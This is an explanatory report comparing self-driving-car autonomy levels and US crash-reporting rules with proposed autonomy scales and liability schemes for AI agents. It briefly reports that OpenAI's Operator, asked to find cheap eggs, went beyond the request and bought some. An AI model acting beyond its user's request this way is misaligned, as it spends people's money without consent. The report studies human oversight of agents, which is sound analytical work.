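Developers of AI agents also advertise autonomy. In March 2024, Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin as the first AI software engineer. The research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks and reported in January 2025 that the agent had succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, with 3 unclear. The result shows that a job title can greatly overstate what an agent can do, but agents have improved greatly since then, so the score is of little use for judging today's products.

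Some developers have been more candid than Musk was in his reply about texting. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it advertised an assistant that could complete whole tasks on its own computer. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote publicly that he would describe it to his family as experimental and would not yet use it for anything high-stakes.

Developers disclose much less about safety tests than about capabilities. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only 4 had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but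 customers can't use those results to decide how closely to supervise an agent.

Names are also a poor guide to what an agent is doing. GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps the same name whether it asks before each action or has permission to act for a whole session, so the permission setting matters much more than the name. This holds even though "Copilot" implies that a human is in charge, which by NHTSA's reasoning should encourage supervision.

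No published experiment appears to have tested whether the way a company advertises an agent affects how carefully people supervise it. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two groups would get the same agent, but one would be told that it "handles your inbox" and the other that it "drafts replies for you to check". Everyone would then review a batch of drafts containing one planted error. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one group and 45% of the other caught the error.

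Such an experiment would miss one way marketing could weaken supervision. The person who buys a car usually drives it, but an executive may buy an agent that other people will supervise. If a sales pitch persuades the executive that the agent can do the work of five people, the company may leave one employee to check all of it. That employee could be skeptical of the agent and still have no time to read what it produces.

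### Banned words, added words and proof

China has gone further than California in restricting the terms carmakers use to advertise driver assistance. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver had been using driver assistance, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for these systems. Such a rule is easy to enforce because officials only have to look for the terms. It also applies to every carmaker, so none loses customers by describing its system modestly.

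Companies can get around a list of banned terms by making the same claim in other words. More than four months after California closed its case, NHTSA was asking Tesla about the phrase "Drives for You" and about a post describing a Tesla, for $99 a month, as "your own @Robotaxi under your supervision". A banned list for agents would run into this problem even sooner, because "autonomous" accurately describes some agents doing some tasks, and there are many ways to say that a product will do your job for you.

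Required wording, such as the "(Supervised)" in Tesla's product name, is better than a footnote because people will see it. But "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still contains the claim the judge found false, and the Maryland results suggest that a warning doesn't cancel the effect of the enthusiastic material around it. For agents, the most useful required wording would be specific to the task, such as a notice that the agent will send emails without asking.

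Regulators can instead require a company to prove a claim before making it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies this principle to AI products. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000, and the final order of February 2025 bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. In another case that year, the FTC said that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Both cases concerned whether the product worked as advertised, not whether customers had stopped checking its output.

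Requiring proof looks like the best of these remedies for agents because it applies to a claim however the company words it. A developer that says its agent can manage a company's invoices would need to test the agent on invoices like its customers', with as little human checking as the advertisement implies, and show how often the agent pays the wrong amount. The results would also help customers decide how many payments to review.

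Someone has to choose the test for a marketing claim, and a company will prefer one that makes its product look good. Tesla advertises crash statistics, for example. In 2026 the Office of Senator Markey published a letter questioning the data behind them, including a claim of "85% less crashes" that rests on a revised method. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar safety device. A developer would also have to repeat its tests after each major update or withdraw the claim. A slogan such as "gives you back time" is too vague to test, so rules about wording still have some role.

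## Autonomy levels for cars and for agents

An SAE level describes very little about a driving feature, although it sounds more neutral than an advertisement. It indicates how the feature's designers meant to divide the driving between the person and the car, but not how well the feature drives or where it works. Two cars can both be Level 2 even if one brakes for every stopped truck and the other for none.

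Researchers have nevertheless adapted the scale for AI agents. *Data Agents* (2026) uses levels L0 to L5, modeled on J3016, to grade agents that manage and analyze data. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the same standard for agents in general. The car scale has been in use for more than a decade, so its problems are a fair guide to those the agent scales will have.

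### Very different systems at one level

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives as an example of Level 2 traffic jam assist, which steers and controls speed only in freeway traffic jams. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which turns left across oncoming traffic, is also Level 2. In a traffic jam, the driver mainly has to watch the car ahead, but a driver using Full Self-Driving has to judge whether the car is about to pull out into too small a gap, and may not be able to tell until it is moving.

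In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Philip Koopman, who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes calling a Level 2 feature "Level 2+" if it can also turn at an intersection or take a ramp. He would regulate such features together with Level 3. The industry already uses the term "Level 2+" loosely, although J3016 rules it out. Koopman's test is easy to apply, but it would not have addressed a crash like the one at Williston, where the car was following one highway.

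J3016 defines each role by the system's design, so in practice the maker assigns the level. The maker has a reason to pick Level 2, because a driver who must supervise is the obvious person to blame. Koopman expects some companies to use the Level 2 designation to evade regulation. That motive would be hard to prove in any one case, but nothing in the scale prevents the practice.

The scale also fits prototypes awkwardly. Uber's test car in Tempe did all the driving, while its operator had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. Koopman points out that J3016 classifies by intent, so a prototype like Uber's can carry the level its developer is aiming for. In an essay for Technology and Society, Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argue that a car that needs a backup driver can be no higher than Level 3, which would classify Uber's car as it was on the night of the crash.

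Nor does a level change when the supervisor stops watching, as the San Antonio driver did.

### A scale that looks like a ladder

NHTSA and a German highway research institute each published levels of driving automation before SAE International did. NHTSA's levels, published in 2013, ran from 0 to 4. SAE largely adopted the German version and added Level 5, for a car that can drive anywhere a person can. Stayton and Stilgoe consider Level 5 a fiction because every real system has limits. They quote John Krafcik, then head of the robotaxi company Waymo, who announced in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived and said a year later that he doubted anyone would reach Level 5.

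Stayton and Stilgoe's larger complaint is that numbering the levels implies progress from one to the next. SAE International's 2018 edition describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and don't rank them. But people naturally assume that Level 4 is better than Level 3 and harder to build. Level 3 may be harder to engineer, because the car has to hand control back to someone who has stopped watching. Stayton and Stilgoe also think the levels have shifted effort toward sensors and computing and away from better maps, connected roads and slow shuttles. This is plausible but hard to test, because companies had good commercial reasons to want driverless taxis however they were classified.

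Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, suggests names based on what the person has to do.

| Mode | The person's job | Who answers for driving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive, with help | The driver |
| Supervised | Watch the road and take over instantly | The driver, unless no reasonable driver could have intervened |
| Automated | Ignore the driving, but look after passengers, cargo and any crash | The vehicle |
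| Autonomous | Nothing | The vehicle, which also handles problems such as a flat tire |
| Road testing | Supervise a prototype, with special training | The testing organization |

Under these names, the Tempe operator falls into a separate category, and a driver is not at fault when the car does something nobody could have corrected in time. Koopman also requires an effective driver monitor in the supervised mode, which Level 2 does not.

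Renaming the modes doesn't settle where one ends and the next begins. Koopman counts Level 3 as supervised because he reads J3016 as requiring the driver to be ready even without notice. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* describes a Level 3 user who must respond when the car issues a request and may get at least a few seconds to prepare. A driver deciding whether to look at a phone needs to know which reading is right. A carmaker could also label a system "supervised" even if no ordinary person could supervise it.

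### Why lawmakers want shared terms

The levels let people say who is responsible for what. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, states the main rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A legislature can build on that by requiring whoever is driving to be licensed and sober. If every carmaker used its own vocabulary, each law would have to define the products it covered. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, and according to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

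Koopman replies that no government should write the levels into safety regulations, because J3016 is not a safety standard. For example, it does not prohibit carmakers from letting a Level 2 system run on roads it was never designed for. He also points out that a European regulation on automated lane keeping in slow traffic does not mention SAE levels.

That example shows that lawmakers can define duties directly. Lawmakers can use a level to specify which cars a rule covers, but they still have to spell out what the maker must build and what the driver must do. The same is likely true of agents.

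### Five roles for an agent's user

Like Koopman's modes, the most widely used of the agent scales described here starts with the person's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. To show this, they imagine the same agent, with the same tools, working at all five levels on a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

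| Level | The user's role | Who plans the report | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user, while the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both, and the user may keep some tasks | The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for preferences and feedback | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
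| L4 | Approver | The agent, which shows its plan without asking for comments | The user supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off on chosen actions |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The last column improves on SAE's scale because it lets an outsider check whether a product gives its user the controls that go with the role. Some products don't provide those controls. Staufer and colleagues' *2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents, even though those 4 act autonomously.

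But a role is still only what the developer intended. Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator as L2, where user and agent collaborate. Yet when a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, it went beyond the request and bought some, with hardly any collaboration from the user.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, rather than the developer, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence of how it behaves, the body would run private tests, and adding a tool would require renewing the certificate. This would fix a weakness of the car scale. But users can change an agent's autonomy themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users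 can turn on automatic approval of everything. A certificate stating the maximum would have to describe that setting, even for a customer who never uses it.

A deeper problem with the proposed test is that it mostly measures ability. An evaluator sets a pass mark and lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent passes, it is L5; otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. Putting a better model in the same product could move the agent from L3 to L5 without anyone having changed how it deals with its user. The design also affects the result, because an agent that waits for approval would stall when tested alone, but a developer can't tell from the score whether ability or design caused it.

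### Moving liability with the level

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief the think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses autonomy levels to help decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Its model is British law on self-driving cars. As Interface describes it, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how the car drives itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. For civil claims, a 2018 act requires an insurer to pay the victim promptly and lets it then try to recover the money from the company responsible.

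Interface sorts agents into five levels based on how wide a range of tasks the agent handles, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and websites. The less control users have, the more liability moves to developers, including whoever built the model, the scaffolding and other parts of the agent. Interface would often hold these developers jointly responsible, so that a victim doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

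The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift from users to developers. In its summary, the shift starts at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, users stay in charge through Level 3 and liability moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. Suppose a Level 3 agent deletes a supplier's files from a shared folder. Under the main text, the supplier's claim is against the user, but under the summary, the developer may owe part of it. Many disputes could involve Level 3 agents, because Interface expects stricter liability at the highest levels to push developers toward Level 3 and 4 products with approval steps.

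Interface thinks this pressure would produce better controls. It might, but the cheapest control to add is an "approve" prompt. If adding one lowers a product's autonomy level and shifts liability to the customer, a developer has good reason to do it whether or not anybody reads the prompt. Carmakers have the same incentive to choose Level 2. Interface partly guards against this by asking how much control users can realistically exercise and by calling for safeguards for when oversight falls short. A court would then need evidence of how often people in the user's position catch mistakes, which could come from planting errors and counting how many they catch.

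Developer liability carries the opposite risk, that users who know the developer will pay may deploy a Level 5 agent without much thought. Interface therefore wants both to bear some liability. It would also consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, for Level 5 agents and possibly some at Level 4.

British law requires official authorization before anyone may use a car as self-driving, so its owner can rely on a regulator's judgment that it is safe. Agents have no such safeguard, and a company choosing one must rely mainly on the developer's word. Interface also acknowledges that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads as of April 2025, so there was little evidence that the liability rules worked.

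### Reading autonomy from code

If liability depends on a level, somebody has to measure it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to do this by reading source code without running the agent. They chose AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored ten applications that use it as low, middle or high on five attributes:

- **Actions:** from conversation only to running any code.
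- **Environment:** from tight limits to full access to the internet and the local machine.
- **Orchestration:** from a fixed sequence of steps to interactions with no set end.
- **Human involvement:** from always consulting a person to never doing so.
- **Observability:** from dashboards for users to no logs at all.

Some of this is easy to find, such as AutoGen's setting for whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications scored high on this attribute, meaning that their agents never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code. GPT-Academic always consulted a person but could also run any code, with full access and no set end, a combination that an overall score would have hidden.

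Three researchers rated the applications. Cihon and colleagues measured how well the ratings agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call the overall score of 0.64 substantial, but the score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers add custom tools that are hard to assess. This is a serious weakness because what an agent can do largely determines how much damage it can cause.

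Inspecting code is safe and takes few resources. It can show whether an isolated environment exists before anyone relies on it, but not which setting a user will choose or whether they will give a prompt any attention.

### Separating capability from permission

A company's most capable employee may still need a signature to spend money. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same idea to agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. They grade what a system can do from C1, such as a program that recognizes patterns, to C5, which can run an entire operation. They grade what it may do separately:

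- **A1:** carry out a limited task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** give advice, while people take all the actions.
- **A3:** act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action, or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** pursue a goal within limits that people set beforehand, without approval of each step.
- **A5:** run within set policies, without routine human intervention.

A system's capability determines the highest autonomy level it can be given. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until they consider the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the system goes back for redesign.

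One of ExxonMobil's systems finds gaps in drilling data and repairs them. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability but is limited to giving advice, at A2, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo. These decisions are sensible, and a capability score alone would not have led to them. But the company picked both examples itself and has published no results comparing different permission levels.

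The ceiling is also questionable. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, a C1 program can never go above A1, yet a very simple program is often the safest thing to leave running alone. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator and works unsupervised all day. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with the limit in their table.

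*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one setting for whether an agent may take part in an action and another for how independently it may do so. A company could, for example, let an agent handle payments but require a person's approval for each one.

### Adding other risks

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng's levels with twelve risk scores, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores cover factors such as how many systems the agent can reach, how sensitive its data is, whether its actions are reversible, and how many people a failure would affect. An agent that scores 3 on any factor or operates at L5 is placed in the highest of three tiers. Agents in that tier need the strictest controls, including validation by an outside party.

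The rule prevents an average from hiding one serious risk. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 averages about 1.17, which looks harmless. Liu and colleagues also calculate the average, but under their published rules it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and any such score already takes the agent out of the lowest tier.

This caution may put many agents in the top tier. Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible. If a reviewer using ARC agreed, an agent that sends routine appointment reminders would be in the same tier as one that moves money between banks. A company with hundreds of agents would then need some other way to decide which to examine first.

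### One coding agent, three settings

The coding agent for the invented online shop shows how much the choice of scheme matters. If it can plan and finish a bug fix by itself, it is C4 in Zheng and colleagues' scheme under every setting.

| Permission setting | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every edit and command | L1, though the agent does the planning | A3 |
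| Edits and tests freely, but asks before code goes live | L4 | A3 |
| Never asks | L5, or L4 if it still stops for help when stuck | A3 if someone supervises and it can change only its own branch; A4 if it works unsupervised on the live shop |

The setting in which the agent asks for approval most often is hard to assign to a level. Feng and colleagues say that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which points to L1. But an L1 user also does the planning, and in this setting the agent plans while the user clicks "approve", so the user's daily work would look more like L4.

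When the shop stops requiring approval for edits, the agent rises three levels on Feng's scale but stays where it was on Zheng's. Zheng's scale depends on whether someone can undo the change, and the shop can discard edits to a separate branch. Feng's scale is better for describing what the user has to do all day, and Zheng's is better for judging possible damage. An agent that never asks for approval but runs on an isolated machine could easily be safer than one that asks constantly and has access to the live database.

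Claude Code also has an "auto mode" that doesn't rely on the user to approve each action. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, considers it better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he was discussing. Under Zheng's scheme, auto mode could count as a safeguard at A3. It doesn't fit Feng's roles well, because the approver is neither the user nor the agent.

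### Levels that change during a task

J3016 assigns a level to whichever feature is running, which works fairly well when a car has a few features and an icon for each. Agents change roles more often, sometimes without any indication. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4 and observe that the same chat window can go from answering a question to acting on websites without the user expecting it. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, are at L1 to L3 while a customer sets them up, but can reach L5 afterward, when a database change triggers them without human involvement.

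The user's role can also change from minute to minute. When Anthropic studied why Claude Code stops during a task, it found that 35% of stops offered the user a choice of approaches, which makes the user a consultant, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and the data are from late 2025 and early 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the variety.

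Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy, and that tests before release can't fully describe it. It also argues that governments shouldn't require approval of every action. As an AI company, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its data suggest that a single autonomy level assigned to a product would often be wrong.

Assigning a level to each kind of action makes more sense. The office manager's agent could read invoices at L5 and send emails at L4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes setting autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm balances the burden of review.

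For example, suppose checking an action costs $1 of staff time and the agent makes a mistake 1% of the time. If a mistake in an internal note costs $20, the expected loss is 20 cents, so checking isn't worth it. If a mistaken payment costs $5,000, the expected loss is $50, and a reviewer who catches only half the mistakes still saves $25 for each dollar spent. In practice, estimating the error rate is the hard part, particularly for a new agent.

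### One supervisor, many agents

Every scheme so far describes one agent and its user, but people increasingly run several agents at once. If someone supervises 12 coding agents that each ask for approval 6 times an hour, and a careful check takes 2 minutes, every hour of requests needs 144 minutes of checking. One person could handle at most 5 agents, with no time for anything else. Each of the 12 is still at L4, with the user as approver, even though the user can't properly check most of the requests.

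According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the 2021 revision of J3016 distinguishes "remote assistance", which means giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that is stuck, from "remote driving", which means taking over tasks such as steering and braking. One person could plausibly advise many vehicles, but driving more than one at a time would be reckless. Similarly, a person overseeing 12 AI agents is giving remote assistance if they only answer occasional questions, but is closer to driving 12 cars if they must approve every important action.

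Feng and colleagues define a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request, so a sub-agent that asks its parent agent for approval is at L4 even if no human ever sees the request. Among the 2026 proposals, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* reserves its top level for agents that can delegate authority to others, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts agents that can create sub-agents at the top of its autonomy scale. A supervisor can at least tell from these levels that overseeing one agent may mean overseeing many, but a company would still need to limit how many agents one person supervises.

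### Who uses the agent scales

None of the agent scales described here comes from a government or an official standards body. ExxonMobil uses its own scale in its internal reviews of AI projects. The Responsible AI Institute, which developed ARC, uses Feng's levels, and so does the *AI Agent Index*, which Feng co-wrote.

Cihon and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act recognizes varying degrees of autonomy, and that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described autonomy levels in 2005, long before agents built on language models existed. Classification is much further along for cars. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization jointly issued the 2021 edition of J3016, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

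Without a common standard, the same level number can mean very different things. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send emails, manage files and run commands on a computer. It rated them only L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale because they couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. On Feng's scale, agents that act this freely could be at L4 or L5. A law that required extra checks from Level 3 up would exempt these agents under Mirsky's scale but could cover them under Feng's.

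### What needs its own axis

Autonomy levels are useful for assigning responsibilities. For example, a level can make the user responsible for approving payments and the developer responsible for providing a way to stop the agent. If both deny responsibility, a court can start from those assignments. Problems arise when people also use levels to measure risk.

Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy and risk of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, each from 1 to 10, and found that the two can differ widely. Routine checks of whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are a model's rough judgments, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the difference is plausible.

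Reversibility needs a separate entry for a similar reason. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. A sent email is equally hard to recall whether or not a manager approved it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* likewise separates autonomy from the consequences of failure in a given field, such as aviation or finance.

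The table compares two invented office agents that are both at L4 for their main task.

| | Emails suppliers | Pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Approves each message | Approves each payment |
| Access | The mailbox, and the accounts for reading only | The accounts and the company's bank |
| Reversibility | Can send a correction, but can't recall the message | Depends on the bank and the recipient |
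| Stakes | Confusion, or a leaked detail | Up to $10,000 a day, the limit at the bank |
| Agents per supervisor | 1 | 12 |

These agents would look the same if classified only by level, though few companies would want the payment agent running under the supervision shown here. Each row of the table describes something the company can change. For example, it could lower the bank limit or give the supervisor fewer agents without changing the level.

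The developer can fill in only part of such a table. It knows which controls the product has and which actions it can undo, but not whether a customer will connect the agent to a test account or to the company's main one. The customer has to fill in the access and the stakes, and update them whenever someone gives the agent a new password.

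## How the US crash-reporting order works and what its data miss

An autonomy level assigns responsibilities before anything goes wrong. To learn what happens on the road, NHTSA has required companies since June 2021 to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The requirement comes from Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA has since amended three times.

Carmakers already had to file quarterly "early warning" reports, but these were of little use for finding problems with automation. According to the *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which NHTSA wrote to justify keeping the order, a carmaker had to include a death only if someone had alleged a defect. The reports also didn't identify which cars had driving automation.

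### Who reports, and when

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, equipment makers and operators of automated fleets. Drivers and owners don't have to report anything.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if at least one reporting trigger applies. A reporting trigger is a condition that makes an event reportable. Level 2 crashes have four:

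- Somebody dies.
- Somebody goes to a hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user".
- An airbag deploys.

The injured person or deployed airbag can be in any vehicle involved. Until June 2025, towing any of the vehicles away was a fifth trigger for Level 2 systems, but it now applies only to systems at Level 3 and above. In March 2026 the NTSB still listed all five triggers for Level 2, which doesn't match the order's current text.

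The 30-second window captures crashes in which the automation had just switched off. Most of the accidental overrides in NHTSA's Autopilot review led to a crash within 5 seconds, and a rule covering only systems that were on at impact could have missed those crashes. The order even counts a driver's failed attempt to turn the system on. The window also captures some crashes unrelated to automation, such as when a driver takes over at a highway exit and hits a cyclist 25 seconds later, but this is acceptable in a system meant to flag crashes for a closer look.

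The 2025 amendment relaxed several of the rules for Level 2:

| Event | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report in 1 day, update within 10 days | Report in 5 days |
| Airbag only | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| Tow-away only | Report in 5 days | No report |
| A month with nothing to report | File a report confirming it | No report |

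NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The change seems sensible. Ending the monthly confirmations saved work too, but companies no longer have to state regularly that they know of no crashes.

The five-day deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, not when the crash happens. Notice can come from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

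### Plans for a permanent rule

The current version of the order runs for three years from April 24, 2025. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, reported that the agency would propose one that November. In late May 2026, NHTSA still described the proposal as planned.

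Meanwhile, NHTSA needed White House approval to continue collecting the reports, and it asked for public comments. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the 14 comments it received. Most commenters supported keeping the order but wanted changes, such as a different definition of "notice", reports of near misses, or independent checks of what companies submit. NHTSA kept the order as it was. It argued that most of the changes would add work or require a costly overhaul, and that waiting to verify reports would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh.

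### One company files most of the reports

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB examined the Level 2 reports that NHTSA received from July 2021 through December 2025. It left out companies testing more highly automated vehicles.

| Incidents reported | Number of carmakers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 9 |
| 10 to 31 | 8 |
| 60 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 2,439 | 1 (Tesla) |

Tesla accounted for about 85% of the total, perhaps partly because its customers use its systems more or because the systems crash more often. But other carmakers also sell many cars with Level 2 features. A study by NHTSA and nine carmakers other than Tesla found that 54% of those companies' 2023 models had lane centering. It would be surprising if nine companies had each had fewer than ten serious crashes in four and a half years.

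The NTSB thinks the main difference between companies is how they learn of crashes. About 74% of all the reports came from telematics, the data a vehicle sends wirelessly to its maker, and Tesla submitted 95% of those. For the other carmakers combined, the NTSB's figures imply that only about a quarter of reports came from telematics. The rest came mostly from people, such as customers filing claims.

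Ford filed 35 reports in that period, and telematics isn't known to have alerted it to any customer's crash. Two reports list telematics as the source. One involved a pickup in which Ford was testing automation still in development. In the other, the driver told Ford about the crash, according to the written description. The source for 11 more reports is unknown.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Both times it informed NHTSA, as the order required. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but the data didn't include whether BlueCruise was on. Another Ford program collected data on BlueCruise use but wasn't designed to detect crashes and didn't transmit whether an airbag had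 deployed. Ford had much of the technology needed to detect crashes involving BlueCruise but had not set it up to do so.

### What Tesla doesn't hear about

Tesla's reports are far more complete, but they also have gaps. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it explained that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a device that lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian. The car also needs a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found crashes in which Autopilot was on but the car had not notified Tesla.

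Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Many of the others were too minor to require a report, so this doesn't mean that Tesla fails to report 82% of the crashes it should. The gap matters most when a crash sends someone to a hospital without setting off any of these devices, as a slow collision with a cyclist might. Tesla may learn of such a crash only if somebody complains.

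Telematics also can't capture all the information the order covers. A car can transmit that its airbag fired, but not that a passenger in the other vehicle went to a hospital an hour later. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that early reports may be incomplete for this reason. Companies must update a report if they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it.

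### Why counts can't rank carmakers

The number of reports a company files is, on average, the product of three things:

Reports = exposure × crash rate × chance that the maker learns of the crash

Exposure is the amount of use, here the miles people drive with the system on. The crash rate is the number of qualifying crashes per mile. Only the crash rate reflects safety, and readers can't determine either figure from the public reports.

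Crash counts can be badly misleading when they aren't adjusted for miles driven. If Makers A and B each have 1,000 qualifying crashes, but Maker B's customers drive half as far, Maker B's system crashes twice as often per mile.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Qualifying crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Qualifying crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
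| Chance that the maker learns of a crash | 80% | 3% |
| Reports filed | 800 | 30 |
| Miles per reported crash | 1.25 million | 16.7 million |

Judged by the number of reports, Maker A looks nearly 27 times as dangerous as Maker B. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap, but Maker B still looks 13 times as safe as Maker A when it is half as safe. If Maker B installed better telematics and learned of 80% of its crashes, its reports would rise from 30 to 800 without any change in how its cars drive.

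The order therefore gives carmakers an incentive not to learn about their crashes. A company that invests in doing so has more to report and looks worse in the news, while one that relies on customers to call can file only 30 reports and still comply fully.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy organization, asked NHTSA to close this gap by requiring companies to identify and report crashes whenever they have the technical ability to receive the data. NHTSA replied that "notice" already covers information from any source, not just telematics. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the definition covers only information that has reached the company. Under Consumer Reports' proposal, however, a company could avoid the duty by building cars that transmit less.

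Changes in the number of reports over time also don't show whether Level 2 driving is becoming safer. NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, an estimate it considers high but consistent with what it has received since the 2025 amendment. The NTSB's figures imply an average of about 640 a year since 2021. More cars now have these systems, and the two agencies may be counting differently, but the amendment also removed a reporting trigger, which should have reduced the number.

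### Miles per crash

Companies sometimes publish how many miles their customers drive per crash. These figures account for how far the cars are driven, unlike the counts in the order's database, but they can be just as misleading.

One problem is that crash statistics differ in what they count as a crash. Tesla's figures are mostly for crashes in which an airbag deployed, which make up 18% of all police-reported crashes. If someone compared those figures with a national rate for all police-reported crashes, a car of exactly average safety would seem about five and a half times as safe as average.

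Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Suppose that, with or without automation, drivers crash once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles in cities. Suppose also that people do 90% of their automated driving on highways but only 40% of their manual driving. They would average about 1.5 million miles per crash with the automation on and 0.7 million with it off. The automation would appear to cut the crash rate by more than half, even though it has no effect in this example. A fair comparison would need to match the roads, and preferably also the weather, the age of the cars and the drivers.

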